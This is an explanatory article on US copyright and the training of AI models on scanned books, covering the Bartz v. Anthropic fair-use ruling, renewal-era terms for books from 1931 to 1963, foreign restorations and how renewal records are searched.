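# Is it legal to train AI on scanned books? US copyright terms, renewal records and fair use for books published before 1964

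## What scanning a book copies and when copyright law objects

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, learn to write by processing enormous amounts of text, and their developers value books for their long, well-edited prose. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought millions of printed books, many second-hand, and paid contractors to cut off the bindings, scan the pages and throw the paper away. This is usually called destructive scanning.

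Whether it is legal to train AI on a scanned book in the United States depends first on whether the book is still in copyright. If it isn't, copyright law leaves anyone free to copy it. If it is, the next question is whether the copying was a fair use, meaning a use that US law permits without the owner's consent. A recent novel is clearly in copyright, but deciding whether copying it was fair use can take years of litigation. The copyright status of an obscure book from 1948 can be hard to determine, because it depends on whether somebody filed a renewal with the Copyright Office in the mid-1970s.

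### One book, many copies

Andrea Bartz's novel *The Spare Room* is a convenient example of a scanned book. Bartz was one of three authors who sued Anthropic in August 2024. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is an unusually detailed public account of what an AI developer does with a book once it has one. The order lists *The Spare Room* among the titles that Anthropic bought and scanned, but not among the plaintiffs' titles that the company downloaded from pirate sites, so Anthropic obtained the novel only on paper.

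Buying the book copies nothing. A paperback changes hands, and there are as many copies in the world as before.

The scan is the first copy. Anthropic's contractors stripped each book's binding, trimmed the pages and scanned them into a PDF with a picture of every page and machine-readable text, which text-recognition software produced by matching the shapes on the page to letters. The contractors may have made other copies along the way, but neither side raised them and Alsup did not rule on them. Anthropic then put the PDF in a central digital library, which it planned to keep indefinitely, whether or not it trained a model on a given book.

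Engineers chose subsets of that library for each model and copied the chosen books into a training set. They then made a cleaned version of each copy, without headers, footers, page numbers and other repeated text. Software converted the cleaned text into tokens by breaking it into short runs of characters and replacing each run with a number from a dictionary that Anthropic had made. Anyone with the dictionary could turn the tokens back into something very close to the original words. During training, the computers copied the tokens again and again, and Anthropic admitted that it would be impractical even to estimate the total number of copies.

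Courts have not settled whether a trained model contains copies of the books used to train it. A model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts a little at a time until the model predicts text well. Bartz and her co-plaintiffs argued that the finished weights held "compressed" copies of their books, complete enough for the model to recite them almost word for word, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California assumed this without deciding it. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which does not bind judges, the answer depends on the model and the work. If a model can produce a passage nearly verbatim when the user's prompt did not supply it, the weights must contain the passage in some form. Anyone who copies those weights, including a company that had no part in the training,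 then copies the passage too.

Some of the people who sent comments to the Copyright Office disagreed. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, pointed out that the image generator Stable Diffusion takes up about 4 gigabytes and its training images around 80,000, so the model could not contain the whole collection, however compressed. Others replied with examples of memorised works, such as a portrait that an image model reproduced almost exactly when given the sitter's name. Both points can be right, because a model too small to store every image could still store a few famous ones. Judges in the early cases divided along similar lines. One called it "nonsensical" to treat Meta's Llama models as infringing works in themselves, in a case where the authors had not alleged that the models could output their books. Another let artists proceed against the users of an image model because the artists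 had alleged that protected parts of their pictures survived inside it.

Text that a chatbot shows its users could be another copy. The plaintiffs in Bartz v. Anthropic alleged no such copies, because Anthropic had placed filtering software between the model and the public.

### The reproduction right, the distribution right and first sale

Copyright is a bundle of separate exclusive rights. Section 106 of title 17 of the U.S. Code has six of them, and two matter most for scanned books. The reproduction right is the owner's right to make copies of the work. The distribution right is the owner's right to put copies in the hands of the public by sale, rental, lending or any other transfer of ownership. (There is also a right over derivative works, such as translations and film versions, which Bartz and her co-plaintiffs chose not to invoke.)

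In copyright law, a "copy" is a physical object, including a disk, from which a person or machine can read the work for "more than transitory duration". A PDF on a server qualifies, and so does a file of tokens. It is less certain whether the batches of text held in memory for an instant during training qualify. The Copyright Office compared two older cases. In one, software loaded into a computer's memory counted as a copy because it stayed there long enough for a technician to diagnose faults. In the other, a television stream that passed through a buffer in pieces lasting no more than 1.2 seconds did not. The question matters little for book scanning, which produces many durable copies that a copyright owner could object to.

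Copying a book can infringe copyright even if no copy is sold. The House report on the 1976 Copyright Act, in a passage reprinted as a note in the U.S. Code, gives the example of a printer who infringes the reproduction right by making copies without selling any. A developer that keeps its scans in-house therefore does not infringe the distribution right but may still infringe the reproduction right. In the Copyright Office's view, deleting the files afterwards does not help, because any infringement happened when the developer made them.

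Under section 109 of title 17 of the U.S. Code (2021), the owner of a lawfully made copy may sell or otherwise dispose of that physical copy without the copyright owner's permission. Lawyers call this rule first sale. In *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons, Inc.*, a Supreme Court case about a student who resold cheap foreign editions of textbooks, Justice Breyer (2013) explained the rule with a copy of Saul Bellow's novel *Herzog*. Once someone has lawfully sold that copy, the buyer and every later owner may dispose of it as they wish, because the first sale has "exhausted" the copyright owner's distribution right.

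According to the House committee's note to section 109 in the U.S. Code, the owner of a copy may destroy it but has no right to reproduce the work in it just because they own the copy. First sale also doesn't help someone who has only borrowed or rented the book. If a developer buys *The Spare Room*, cuts it up, scans it and throws away the pages, first sale covers the cutting and the disposal, but the developer needs some other justification for the scan.

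### Which books are still in copyright

All these rights end when the copyright does, and the work enters the public domain, the body of works that copyright does not protect. Tucker (2025) explained in *Lifecycle of Copyright*, on the Copyright Office's blog, that anyone may then reproduce, perform or adapt the work without permission, although laws other than copyright may still apply to it.

Dashiell Hammett's *The Maltese Falcon* was published in 1930 and entered the US public domain on 1 January 2026, along with William Faulkner's *As I Lay Dying* and the first four Nancy Drew mysteries. A developer could put a 1930 copy of Hammett's novel through every step that *The Spare Room* went through, and even sell the scans, without infringing copyright. The developer would not need fair use, which is an exception to the owner's exclusive rights, because those rights have expired.

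For books first published in the United States, the date of publication sorts most of the rest. In December 2026 the groups are these:

| First published | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1930 or earlier | In the public domain |
| 1931 to 1963 | In copyright only if someone renewed it in the 28th year; otherwise in the public domain |
| 1964 to 1977 | In copyright, whether or not anyone renewed it |
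| 1978 onward | In copyright, generally until 70 years after the author's death |

The cutoff in the table's top line moves forward a year every 1 January. Russell (2026), in *Welcome to 1930!*, expects books from 1931 to enter the public domain on 1 January 2027. The cutoff between 1963 and 1964 is fixed. Renewal was required for works before it and optional for works after it, according to the U.S. Copyright Office circular *Extension of Copyright Terms*. The table also assumes that the publisher printed a proper copyright notice in the book, as nearly all commercial publishers did. A book published without one before 1978 is generally in the public domain, according to a chart from Truman State University.

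For three of the four rows, the date on the copyright page is enough to determine a book's copyright status. It is not enough for books from 1931 to 1963, the renewal-era books. Of two novels released by the same publisher in the same month of 1950, one can still be under copyright today while the other is in the public domain.

### Fair use as a defence

If a book is in copyright, the copyright owner must show a valid copyright and copying of original parts of the work to make a case for infringement. With a scanned book, the second is seldom in doubt. The developer's main defence is then fair use, which it has the burden of proving. In Bartz v. Anthropic, for example, Anthropic handed over a spreadsheet of what had gone into its training mixes and then took it back, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held the resulting gaps in the record against the company.

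The test is in section 107 of title 17, part of the U.S. Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights*. It consists of four factors, which a court must consider together:

1. "The purpose and character of the use." What is the copy for? Commercial uses do worse here than nonprofit educational ones, though commerce alone does not settle the matter. Courts look hardest at whether the use is transformative, meaning that it has a new purpose or character and does not simply substitute for the original. This is a matter of degree.
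2. "The nature of the copyrighted work." What kind of work is it? A novel has a stronger claim to protection than a book of tables.
3. "The amount and substantiality of the portion used", measured against the whole work. How much did the copier take? Book scanners take all of it, so the argument moves to whether their purpose required that much.
4. "The effect of the use upon the potential market" for the work, or upon its value. Does the copying cost the owner money? The plainest market harm is a lost sale. Owners of books also point to lost licence fees from AI developers, and to competition from the books that AI systems can write.

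Courts have no formula for weighing the fair use factors. The House committee wrote, in the notes printed under section 107 in the U.S. Code, that "no generally applicable definition is possible" and that each case must be decided on its own facts. Writing in 1976 with photocopiers in mind, the committee expressly wanted judges to stay free to adapt the doctrine during rapid technological change.

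Courts assess fair use separately for each use as well as each case, because the same copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. How finely to divide the uses is disputed. Anthropic argued that it had only ever had one use for the books, training models, and that everything before training was a step towards it. The authors identified at least two uses, building a permanent library and training particular models from it. The Copyright Office also favours looking at each use separately, but it adds that compiling a dataset is rarely anyone's ultimate purpose, so a court has to consider the eventual product.

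The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sided with the authors on this point, but they won only in part. It found that the training copies and the scans of purchased books were fair use, but declined to find the same for the library of pirated books. The PDF of *The Spare Room* on Anthropic's servers and any tokens that engineers made from it were both fair uses, but for different reasons. The PDF was fair use because it replaced a paperback that Anthropic had bought and destroyed.

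## How long copyright lasts for US books published from 1930 to 1978

*The Spare Room* is clearly in copyright. Four statutes, from 1909, 1976, 1992 and 1998, determine when the copyright in a mid-twentieth-century book ends, or whether it ended decades ago. Congress repeatedly changed the terms of existing copyrights, so a 1950 novel whose author renewed the copyright has had three different expiry dates.

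### Two terms of 28 years

Under the U.S. Congress' *An Act to Amend and Consolidate the Acts Respecting Copyright* (1909), which lawyers call the 1909 Act, copyright in a book lasted for a first term of 28 years from the date of first publication. A renewal term of another 28 years, for a total of 56, followed only if, during the last year of the first term, someone applied to the Copyright Office for it and the Office registered the application.

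For most books the right to renew belonged to the author, even if the publisher had owned the copyright during the first term. If the author had died, the right went to the widow, widower or children, or if there were none, to the executors, or if there was no will, to the next of kin. The copyright owner could renew only certain kinds of work, including encyclopaedias, posthumous books and books written by employees for their employer. An ordinary novel therefore stayed in copyright only if somebody filed for renewal in the name of the author or the right relative more than 25 years after publication.

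The owner usually needed two registrations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Renewal Registration* (2021), a chapter of the manual its examiners follow. The first covered the first copyright term and could be made at any time during that term, and the second was the renewal. An owner who had never registered the book could submit both claims together in the last year of that term, and the Office would hold the renewal until it had finished with the first claim. Works under the Universal Copyright Convention, an international treaty, needed only the renewal.

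Under these rules, a renewed book from 1930 would have entered the public domain in 1986. Congress lengthened the renewal term twice, so it entered on 1 January 2026 instead.

### From 56 years to 95

Congress first lengthened copyright terms in the Copyright Act of 1976, which took effect on 1 January 1978. The act gave new works a single term. For books already in copyright, it kept the two terms but extended the second from 28 years to 47, which raised the maximum from 56 years to 75. Copyrights that had already been renewed got the extra 19 years automatically.

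Congress also kept the renewal requirement for books still in their first term. The House committee reasoned that many people had already signed contracts that depended on future renewals, and that cutting off or altering their interests would be "unfair and immensely confusing" (report excerpted in CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes*).

The Sonny Bono Copyright Term Extension Act, which took effect on 27 October 1998, lengthened copyright a second time. It added 20 years to the renewal term, making it 67 years, which together with the first term of 28 years gives the present total of 95. The Act applied only to copyrights still in force on that date. Books from 1922 and earlier had left copyright by the end of 1997. Books from 1923 were about two months from expiry, and the Act extended their protection to the end of 2018.

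The cutoff did not move for twenty years after that, so many older guides give 1923 as the dividing line, including the 2011 revision of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Duration of Copyright*, a circular for the general public. A later circular from the Office, revised in January 2025, gives 1930, which was correct for that year. As of December 2026, the cutoff is 1931.

Neither extension brought back a copyright that had already ended. An unrenewed book from 1940 entered the public domain in 1968 and was still there after the 1976 and 1998 Acts. (Some foreign books are an exception, because Congress restored their US copyrights from 1996.)

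### Why the line falls between 1963 and 1964

Congress abolished compulsory renewal on 26 June 1992, but only for copyrights that began between 1 January 1964 and 31 December 1977. For those books, the renewal term starts whether or not anyone files for renewal.

The cutoff is 1964 because the first term of a book published that year was still running when Congress acted in 1992. By then, first terms ran to the end of the calendar year, so a 1964 book's first term ended on 31 December 1992. A 1963 book's first term had ended on 31 December 1991, and it could no longer be renewed. Unrenewed books from 1963 had been in the public domain for less than six months when Congress acted.

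Owners of books from 1964 to 1977 could still file a renewal in the 28th year, and the Act gave them benefits for doing so. A certificate from a renewal filed on time counts in court as initial evidence that the copyright is valid. Filing on time also gave the renewal owner more control over older adaptations. If nobody filed in time, the maker of an existing film version could keep using it during the renewal term under the original licence. Some books from these years therefore have no renewal record, but all of them got the full 95 years, so an empty search result for a 1968 novel doesn't mean that it is out of copyright.

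### The renewal window, and a book from 10 May 1950

The time limits for filing also changed in 1978. Under the 1909 Act, the copyright term and the renewal period both ran from the exact date of publication. The owner of a book published on 10 May 1949 could renew its copyright between 10 May 1976 and 10 May 1977. Without a renewal, the copyright ended on 10 May 1977.

Section 305 of the current statute, as published by the U.S. Copyright Office, extends every copyright term to the end of the calendar year in which it would otherwise expire. The renewal filing period changed accordingly, running from 31 December of the 27th year to 31 December of the 28th. For any book published in 1951, it ran from 31 December 1978 to 31 December 1979, whatever the month of publication.

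Books from 1950 were caught between the two systems. Take a novel that came out on 10 May 1950 with a proper copyright notice:

1. Under the 1909 Act its first term would have ended on 10 May 1978, so the renewal window opened a year earlier, on 10 May 1977.
2. On 1 January 1978 the new Act took effect. It moved the end of the first term, and with it the last day for filing, to 31 December 1978.
3. The author therefore had almost twenty months in which to renew, where the 1909 Act had allowed twelve.

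The 2004 revision of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Duration of Copyright* describes this as a special transitional situation and confirms that an owner who did not file for renewal in 1977 could still file at any time in 1978. The Office's circular on extended terms gives the example of a similar book, copyrighted on 29 July 1950 and renewed on 1 September 1977, which is protected through the end of 2045.

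The May novel has the same expiry date if someone renewed its copyright. Under the 1909 Act, its second term would have ended on 10 May 2006. The 1976 Act moved the end date to 31 December 2025, and the 1998 Act moved it to 31 December 2045. Without the 1998 extension, the novel would have entered the public domain on 1 January 2026, the same day as renewed books from 1930.

If nobody renewed it, the copyright ended on 31 December 1978, and the novel has been in the public domain since 1 January 1979.

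### The dates for each year

A book with the full 95-year term enters the public domain on 1 January of its publication year plus 96. An unrenewed book from 1950 to 1963 entered the public domain on 1 January of its publication year plus 29. Copyright in an unrenewed book from before 1950 ended on the 28th anniversary of publication. The table applies these rules to books first published in the United States with a proper notice.

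| First published | Renewed in the 28th year? | Last day of copyright | In the public domain from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | Yes | 31 December 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| 1931 | Yes | 31 December 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| 1931 | No | 28th anniversary, in 1959 | The following day |
| 1950 | Yes | 31 December 2045 | 1 January 2046 |
| 1950 | No | 31 December 1978 | 1 January 1979 |
| 1963 | Yes | 31 December 2058 | 1 January 2059 |
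| 1963 | No | 31 December 1991 | 1 January 1992 |
| 1964 | Not needed | 31 December 2059 | 1 January 2060 |
| 1977 | Not needed | 31 December 2072 | 1 January 2073 |
| 1978 | Does not apply | Usually 70 years after the author's death | 1 January 2048 at the earliest |

For books from 1963, a single filing in 1991 separates a book that became free in 1992 from one that stays protected until 2059.

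### Books from 1978 onward

Works created on or after 1 January 1978 have a single copyright term with no renewal. Copyright lasts until 70 years after the author's death, or after the last surviving author's death if two or more people wrote the book together. Works made for hire, such as a reference book written by a publisher's staff, are protected for 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first. The same term applies to anonymous and pseudonymous books, unless the Copyright Office's records identify the author.

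For 1978, the table can give only an earliest date, because the actual date depends on when the author died. The earliest date comes from section 303 of the statute, which covers works that existed as unpublished manuscripts before 1978, as many books published that year did. These works get the same terms as new ones, but if they were published by the end of 2002, their copyright cannot end before 31 December 2047. Without that minimum, the copyright in a novel published in 1978 from the papers of a writer who died in 1960 would expire at the end of 2030.

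Books published just before and just after the start of 1978 can have very different copyright terms. A novel published in December 1977 stays in copyright through 2072, regardless of who wrote it or when they died. A novel published a month later by an author who died in 1980 enters the public domain on 1 January 2051, 22 years before the older book. If the later novel's author is still alive, its copyright will outlast the older book's by decades.

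Death dates can be hard to find for obscure writers, so the statute sometimes lets people presume that an author is dead. Once 95 years have passed since publication, or 120 since creation if that comes sooner, anyone may ask the Copyright Office for a certified report on the author. If the Office's records don't indicate that the author is alive or died less than 70 years ago, the person who asked may presume that the author has been dead for at least 70 years. Relying on that presumption in good faith is a complete defence to an infringement claim. The procedure won't be available for a book from 1978 until the 2070s, unless the manuscript was written long before, so it doesn't help anyone building a training set today.

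### Books without a proper copyright notice

A book could also lose protection on the day it came out if it lacked a copyright notice. Under the 1909 Act, an author secured copyright by publishing the work with a notice, and each copy on sale in the United States had to carry one. A book's notice consisted of the word "Copyright" or the abbreviation "Copr.", the owner's name and the year of publication. The publisher had to print it on the title page or the page immediately after. The Act originally allowed the © symbol only for maps, artworks, photographs and similar works, but the symbol later became acceptable for books too.

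If the publisher left out the notice or got it seriously wrong, the owner lost the right to copyright. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright notice*, a federal regulation, provides that adding the notice to later copies does not restore that right. Whether a notice was adequate depends on the statute in force when the book was first published. The regulation lists common defects, including a missing name, a notice in a foreign language, type too small to read without a magnifying glass, and a notice that could not be seen without tearing the book apart.

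Mistakes in the year have more complicated effects, and some of them blur the line between 1963 and 1964:

- If the year in the notice is earlier than the real year of publication, the term runs from the earlier year. A book that came out in January 1964 with "1963" in its notice did not get automatic renewal. Its owner had to file by the end of 1991.
- If the year is later by one, the Copyright Office may still accept the book. Copyright began when the book went on sale, though, so a novel that reached shops in December 1963 with "1964" in its notice should have needed a renewal as well. Nothing on its copyright page would show this.
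- If the year is later by more than one, the Office treats the book as though it had no notice at all.

A single copy without a copyright notice does not prove that a book is in the public domain. Under section 20 of the 1909 Act, accidentally omitting the notice from particular copies did not destroy the copyright if the owner had tried to comply. The omission only protected innocent copiers who were misled by it from having to pay damages. A developer with one such copy would want to check another from the same printing before treating the book as in the public domain.

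The notice rule became milder in 1978. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's circular *Copyright Notice*, books published before 1 March 1989 still needed a notice, but the copyright could survive a mistake. For example, it survived if only a relatively small number of copies lacked the notice, or if the owner registered the book within five years and made a reasonable effort to add the notice to the remaining copies. Since 1 March 1989 the notice has been optional.

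The *Copyright How-To* from Project Gutenberg, a volunteer library of free e-books, has separate rules for US works published without a proper copyright notice and for those whose copyright nobody renewed. Commercial publishers rarely forgot the notice, so missing renewals probably account for many more of the public-domain books that a developer would buy than missing notices do.

The 1909 Act also generally required English-language books to be typeset, printed and bound in the United States. A copyright became void if the Register of Copyrights demanded the required deposit copies and the owner did not send them within three months (six from abroad or an outlying territory).

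### Two common errors

Books published from 1931 to 1963 are still protected if their copyrights were renewed, the last of them until the end of 2058. People sometimes overlook this and treat every book from before 1964 as free to use. A developer that did so would copy books still under copyright and need a fair-use defence for each of them.

Some US books published after 1930 are already in the public domain because nobody renewed their copyright. Yearly news about the public domain makes it easy to assume they are all still protected. Treisman (2025), in *The cultural works becoming public domain in 2026*, reported for NPR that the copyright on thousands of creations from 1930 would expire at midnight on 1 January 2026. Among American books, this was true only of those whose owners had renewed the copyright. Unrenewed books from 1930 had been in the public domain since 1958. Someone must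 have renewed the copyright on Faulkner's *As I Lay Dying* in 1957 or 1958, or it would have entered the public domain then.

Some books published after 1930 are also in the public domain. An American novel from 1948 that nobody renewed has been in the public domain since 1976, even though its copies still carry a 1948 copyright notice. Books published by the federal government are generally free to copy as well, because the 1909 Act gave no copyright in government publications. A developer that used 1930 as its only cutoff would not infringe by doing so, but it would leave out or pay to license books that it could have copied freely.

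## Unrenewed books that may still be protected

The 1948 novel is in the public domain if nobody renewed its copyright, it was first published in the United States, and all of its text was new that year. A search can miss a renewal filed under a name the searcher didn't check, and most of these conditions are hard to verify from a single copy. Hirtle (2014), who compiled a well-known chart of US copyright terms, wrote that he needed the chart himself because he got the options wrong whenever he relied on memory.

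A developer with millions of books would want to check them by computer. HathiTrust, a digital library run jointly by American research libraries, sorts its books by applying a simple rule to catalogue data. According to the University of California (2022), that rule cannot determine whether a book's copyright was renewed, so a knowledgeable person has to check. Software has improved a great deal since then, and a current language model can read a copyright page or a list of acknowledgements. But some of the facts that decide a book's copyright status appear in neither the book nor the catalogue.

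### Books first published abroad

For most of the twentieth century, a foreign book could lose its US copyright if it lacked a copyright notice or its copyright was not renewed, just as an American book could. In 1994 Congress restored many of these foreign copyrights. Under section 104A, the U.S. Code's *Copyright in restored works*, a restored copyright lasts for the rest of the term the book would have had if it had never entered the US public domain. For most countries, restoration took effect on 1 January 1996. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Restoration Under the URAA* gives the example of a French short story published in 1935 without a copyright notice, whose restored copyright lasts until the end of 2030.

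A published book qualifies only if it meets four conditions:

1. At least one author was a national or resident of an eligible foreign country when the work was created. Any member of the World Trade Organization or of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, is eligible.
2. The book's copyright had not already run out in its home country.
3. It was in the public domain in the United States because of a missed formality, such as renewal or notice, or because the United States did not protect works from that country at the time.
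4. It first came out in an eligible country, and no US edition appeared within the next 30 days.

A hypothetical British novel was published in London on 3 March 1950, and its US copyright was never renewed. If the New York edition came out on 25 March, Congress did not restore the copyright, and the novel has been in the US public domain since 1979. If the New York edition came out in September, the novel is under US copyright until the end of 2045. The New York edition could carry the line "Copyright 1950" in either case.

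Restoration was automatic, so no complete list of restored books exists. The Copyright Office lists owners who filed notices that they meant to enforce their rights, but those notices were aimed at "reliance parties", broadly people who were already using a work or had acquired copies of it while it was in the public domain. Someone who first buys the book today is not normally a reliance party, and the owner can sue them without having filed anything. A book that is missing from the lists may therefore still be under copyright.

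Conductors, musicians and publishers who had been using such works for free challenged the law, but lost at the Supreme Court in *Golan v. Holder* (2012). The Constitution lets Congress grant copyright for "limited Times", and the challengers argued that the time for these works had already passed. They said the limit had been zero for foreign works that the United States had never protected. Justice Ginsburg replied for the majority that a period of exclusivity has to begin before it can end. She also pointed out that the first Copyright Act, in 1790, protected books already in print that people in some states had been free to copy.

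The Court upheld the law 6–2, according to SCOTUSblog's *Golan v. Holder*. In his dissent, Justice Breyer mainly objected that paying authors for works they had already written would not encourage anyone to write a new one. The law covers an estimated "millions" of foreign works, according to JD Supra, a legal news site.

Anyone scanning a book therefore needs to know each author's nationality and residence, the place and date of first publication, and the date of the first US edition. Software can do part of this work. *Finding the Public Domain* (Adler, Bonfiglio and colleagues, 2016) describes how HathiTrust's reviewers used an international file of author names to spot foreign writers and a shared library catalogue to trace editions. Adler and colleagues found no robust tool for checking whether a US edition appeared within 30 days of first publication. Catalogues usually give only a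 year of publication, so finding out can mean comparing registration entries with old trade magazines, one title at a time.

### Text that first appeared in a magazine

In February 1942 *Dime Detective Magazine* printed Cornell Woolrich's story "It Had to Be Murder". The publisher took out one blanket copyright for the whole issue. The executor of Woolrich's estate renewed the copyright in the story in December 1969, so it is protected until the end of 2037. If a publisher had reprinted the story in a 1950 anthology and never renewed the anthology's copyright, the rest of the book might be free to copy, but the story would not be.

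Novels raise the same problem, because many appeared in magazines first, whole or in part. The renewal for J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye* covers "all matter except two incidents". The Online Books Page's *How Can I Tell Whether a Copyright Was Renewed?* explains that two sections of the novel had already been published elsewhere under separate copyrights. If Salinger had not renewed the novel, those two sections could still have been protected.

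A search for the book's title will not find such a renewal. The magazine may have come out a year or more before the book, which makes the renewal window earlier, and its renewal may be listed under periodicals. A blanket renewal does not have to name the individual pieces. A program can pick out a line such as "Parts of this book first appeared in..." and look up the magazine. If the book has no such line, the program would have to compare the text with scans of old magazines, which only works if those magazines have been scanned.

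### Photographs, poems and introductions by other people

An unrenewed book may contain a picture or poem that is still under someone else's copyright. Adler and colleagues used the example of *Love's Blossom*, an illustration by Bessie Pease Gutmann registered in 1927 and renewed in 1955. If a publisher had put it in a 1952 book and let the book's copyright lapse, the picture would have stayed in copyright until its own term ended in 2022. Similarly, if a poet renewed a 1938 poem in 1966, the poem is protected until the end of 2033, even in an unrenewed anthology.

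HathiTrust's reviewers set aside any book with credited material from elsewhere, since that material might still be in copyright. This kept more than 46,000 volumes closed in their first project on American books. Adler and colleagues acknowledged that this was probably far too cautious, since the Copyright Office recorded only 216 renewals for artwork and photographs in 1955 and 256 in 1956. Those figures understate the number of pictures still in copyright, because a picture could also be protected through the renewal of a book or magazine that had printed it earlier. Even so, most illustrations from the period are probably out of copyright.

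Scanning a book copies its pictures even if the developer trains only on text, because the PDF contains an image of every page. Poems, long quotations and introductions also end up in the training text.

Checking a book means listing every credited contributor and searching the renewal records for each one. Software can do much of this for text, because permissions pages tend to use a few set phrases, and it can search for the writer of the introduction as well as the author. Photographs are harder to check because renewal entries describe pictures in words, and in 2016 Adler and colleagues knew of no collection of images that a reviewer could compare a photograph with. An uncredited photograph may be impossible to trace.

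### Adaptations, abridgements and translations

Woolrich's story led to the leading Supreme Court case on works based on older ones. In 1945 he sold the film rights in six stories, including this one, for $9,250, and promised to renew the copyrights and transfer the same rights for the second term. Alfred Hitchcock and James Stewart's company later acquired the rights and made *Rear Window* (1954). Woolrich died in 1968, before he could renew, leaving no widow or child. His executor, a bank, renewed instead and sold the rights to Sheldon Abend, a literary agent, for $650 and a tenth of the proceeds. Abend sued when the film's owners re-released it.

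The film's owners argued, in effect, that the author of a story can't block a film that he had agreed to. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Stewart v. Abend* (1990), which WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, has republished in full. Woolrich could sell only the possibility of renewal, which ended when he died. The film-makers owned what they had added, but they still needed permission from the story's owner to use what they had taken from it. Justice O'Connor considered how the opposite rule would apply to a condensed book, where the person who shortened it may have contributed little and the original author a great deal. She thought it would be odd if the condensed version escaped the original copyright.

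The owners of *Rear Window* still held a copyright in the film. The Court also relied on an earlier appeals case, *Russell v. Price*, about a film of George Bernard Shaw's *Pygmalion* whose own copyright had lapsed. Copying that film still infringed the copyright in the play. *Russell* is the closer comparison for someone scanning unrenewed books. If a publisher brought out an abridgement in 1952 and never renewed its copyright, but the author renewed the copyright in the original 1936 novel, nearly every sentence of the abridgement is protected until the end of 2031.

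Translations can combine this problem with restoration. If the copyright in an American publisher's 1950 translation of a 1935 French novel was not renewed, the translator's English wording is in the public domain. But the French novel may be back in copyright until the end of 2030, and copying the translation also copies the novel's plot, characters and scenes. HathiTrust's first project on American books avoided the issue by excluding translations.

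A program can easily find phrases such as "translated from" and "abridged by", along with the older titles that usually accompany them, and then run the same checks on the original. It would miss an adaptation that doesn't acknowledge its source, unless the developer also had the source and compared the two.

### Revised editions

The date on a revised edition applies only to the material that was new in it. A congressional note on the 1976 Act, reprinted by Justia, says the copyright in a new version covers the added material and has no effect on the status of the old, a point it calls "commonly misunderstood." The 1909 Act had a similar rule for books republished with new matter.

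For example, a chemistry textbook might have been published in 1940 and renewed in 1968, with a revised 1955 edition that nobody renewed. Someone who searches the renewal records only for the 1955 edition will find nothing, yet the text carried over from 1940 is protected until the end of 2035. If the publisher had instead renewed only the 1955 edition, the 1940 text would be in the public domain and the additions would be protected until the end of 2050.

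Sets published over several years need the same care. Adler and colleagues give the example of a four-part work published in 1960, 1965, 1970 and 1979. Only the first part needed a renewal, so finding no renewal record would not show whether the 1965 part is still protected.

Copyright pages often list the years of earlier editions, and a program can read them and look up each edition. It can miss one if the list is incomplete or the first edition had another title. To use only the public-domain parts of an edition that contains some protected text, the developer would also need a copy of the earlier edition to identify the new passages. Software is good at that comparison, but for one old textbook the work may cost more than the text is worth.

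### Renewals that a search can miss

Sometimes the owner did renew the book itself, but the searcher missed the record. A novel published as *The Long Orchard* might have been renewed under its paperback title. The publisher may have registered a cheap paperback as a periodical, as The Online Books Page reports happened with some pulp fiction. The renewal may also be in a name other than the author's, as it was when Woolrich's bank renewed. A married daughter or a distant cousin would be even harder to connect with the book.

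The best safeguard is to search the renewals for the book's original registration number, whatever title or claimant appears there. A renewal record normally cites that registration, as Salinger's does with A56070 of 11 June 1951. But the number isn't printed in the book, so a program must first find the original registration, and an error in copying either record would prevent a match.

Conversely, a renewed book may be in the public domain if the renewal was invalid. Only certain people could renew, so a publisher's renewal of an ordinary novel in its own name may be invalid if the author's widow was alive at the time. Proving that would mean establishing who was alive in the renewal year, what they had signed and whether the publisher was acting on their behalf. Software can flag a claimant who is neither the author nor a relative, but a court might still uphold the renewal, so a cautious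 scanning project would treat any renewal as valid.

### The conditions for treating a book as public domain

Confirming all this takes much more than one failed search. HathiTrust's reviewers had a category for books whose status they could not determine, and a developer could leave such books out or rely on fair use for them. The conditions below apply to US copyright only, since a book that is free in the United States may still be protected in Britain or France. A book published from 1931 to 1963 is in the US public domain if:

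1. Congress did not restore its copyright. It is enough that the book came out in the United States first or within 30 days of its first publication abroad, that none of its authors was a foreign national or resident, or that its copyright had already expired at home when restoration took effect.
2. Nobody renewed it in its 28th year, under any title, claimant or class of work, or else it came out without a valid copyright notice.
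3. Any earlier version of the text, in a magazine or a previous edition, is also in the public domain.
4. So is any work that it adapts, abridges or translates.
5. So is everything in it that belongs to other people, including pictures, poems and introductions.

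## Renewal records, how to search them and how many books were renewed

The Copyright Office kept a record of every renewal it registered, so in principle anyone can find out whether someone renewed the copyright on a given book. But the records are spread across printed volumes, card drawers and several databases, and no single index covers them all. A searcher needs to know which records cover the right year and what each one leaves out.

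### The printed catalogue and the databases

The Catalog of Copyright Entries is the printed list of registrations and renewals that the Copyright Office published from 1891 until the late 1970s. It runs to about 450,000 pages, according to *Unlocking the Record of American Creativity* (2018), the New York Public Library (NYPL) announcement of its project to transcribe the catalog. The volumes are organized by class of work, such as books, periodicals, music and maps, and their entries are brief. The Internet Archive has scans of the whole run, according to The Online Books Page's *Copyright Registration and Renewal Records*.

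Libraries received the Catalog in instalments and bound them in different ways, so two scans of the same volume can differ. Carlstone and colleagues, in *Copyright Renewal of U.S. Books Published in 1932*, found that the University of Michigan's copy of one 1907 volume has 1,343 pages and Cornell's has 1,139. They also cite a 1997 study in which Demas and Brogdon judged the Catalog 97% accurate for registrations and 100% accurate for renewals. If a searcher looks under the right class, year and name and finds no renewal, probably nobody filed one.

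The Catalog condenses a much larger set of records. The U.S. Copyright Office's card catalogue indexes registrations from 1870 to 1977, according to its *Historical Public Records Program*. The Office's *Virtual Card Catalog (Proof of Concept)* has 41.5 million images of the cards, but the Office warns of filing errors and corrupt images and plans no further work on the site. By the autumn of 2025 the Office had also put 19,135 of its original record books online, more than 72% of the collection. It was testing AI tools to extract the details from them, according to its *Annual Report FY 2025*.

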